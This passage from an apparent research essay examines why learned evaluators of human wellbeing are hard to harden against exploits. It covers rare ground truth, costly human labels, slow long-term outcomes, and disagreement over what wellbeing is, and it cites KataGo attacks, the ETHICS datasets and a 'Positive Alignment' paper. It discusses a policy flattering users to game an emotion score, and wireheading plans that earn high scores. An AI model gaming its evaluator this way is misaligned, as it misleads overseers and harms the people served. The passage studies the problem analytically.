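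The lack of a reliable correct answer harms adversarial training most. When the Go program KataGo lost a ring of stones, the result of the game proved that its evaluation had been wrong. When a policy flatters a simulated user, the emotion score is high and the transcript reads as contented, but neither shows that the policy has exploited the evaluator. If raters also like the flattery, retraining the evaluator on their labels will reinforce the mistake.

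Human judgments are also expensive to collect. Mazeika and colleagues' training set contains 11,038 comparisons with nine judgments each, or about 99,000 judgments, not counting the pairs they discarded. That is affordable for short texts and videos. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 exploits to make a reward model noticeably harder to fool, and having nine people judge each of those would cost far less than the original dataset. But a town could not build 1,000 bad plans to see how people live in them, whatever its budget.

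When consequences take years to appear, developers can't retrain an evaluator often. The Go experiment went through nine rounds of attack and defense. If developers of a town-planning evaluator had to wait five years after each round to see how residents fared, nine rounds would take 45 years. They could ask residents after a month instead, but the answers would be another proxy for long-term wellbeing. A plan might do well in the first month and badly in the tenth year, and training on the early answers would train the evaluator to rate such plans highly.

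Disagreement about the definition of wellbeing matters less for the worst exploits. Almost anyone would agree that everyone dying is worse than a car accident, so developers could correct an evaluator that failed to rank them that way without settling what wellbeing is. The disagreement matters more for outcomes that some theories recommend and others condemn. The AI Safety Book discusses *wireheading*, the direct production of pleasure, for example with an electrode in the brain. A plan to wirehead everyone might deserve its high score if wellbeing is nothing but pleasure, but it is an exploit if friendship, knowledge and the freedom to shape one's own life also count. Developers have to choose between these views before they can label the example for retraining.

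Researchers have usually removed scenarios that people disagree about. The ETHICS and video datasets both leave them out, so the evaluators are neither trained nor tested on them. The evaluators also don't reliably recognize when a scenario is contested. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether three models were less certain about controversial examples than about clear ones on another ETHICS task, about right and wrong. The models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of the two kinds of example.

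*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, and notes that current evaluations mostly test for failures such as false statements, social bias and harmful answers. As the paper describes it, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and what it consists of varies with culture, personal development and circumstances. Studies across countries still find common elements, such as the importance of social connection, so an evaluator could learn some things about flourishing that hold nearly everywhere.

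Laukkonen and colleagues want people and communities to decide what a system should aim for, because treating wellbeing as one quantity to maximize risks imposing other people's values on them. This would make the definition clearer for each community, but it would also split the labeled data among them. An evaluator trained only on one town's idea of a good life would have far fewer examples to learn from than one trained on surveys from every town, and the town couldn't assume that an exploit confirmed elsewhere was also bad by its own standards.
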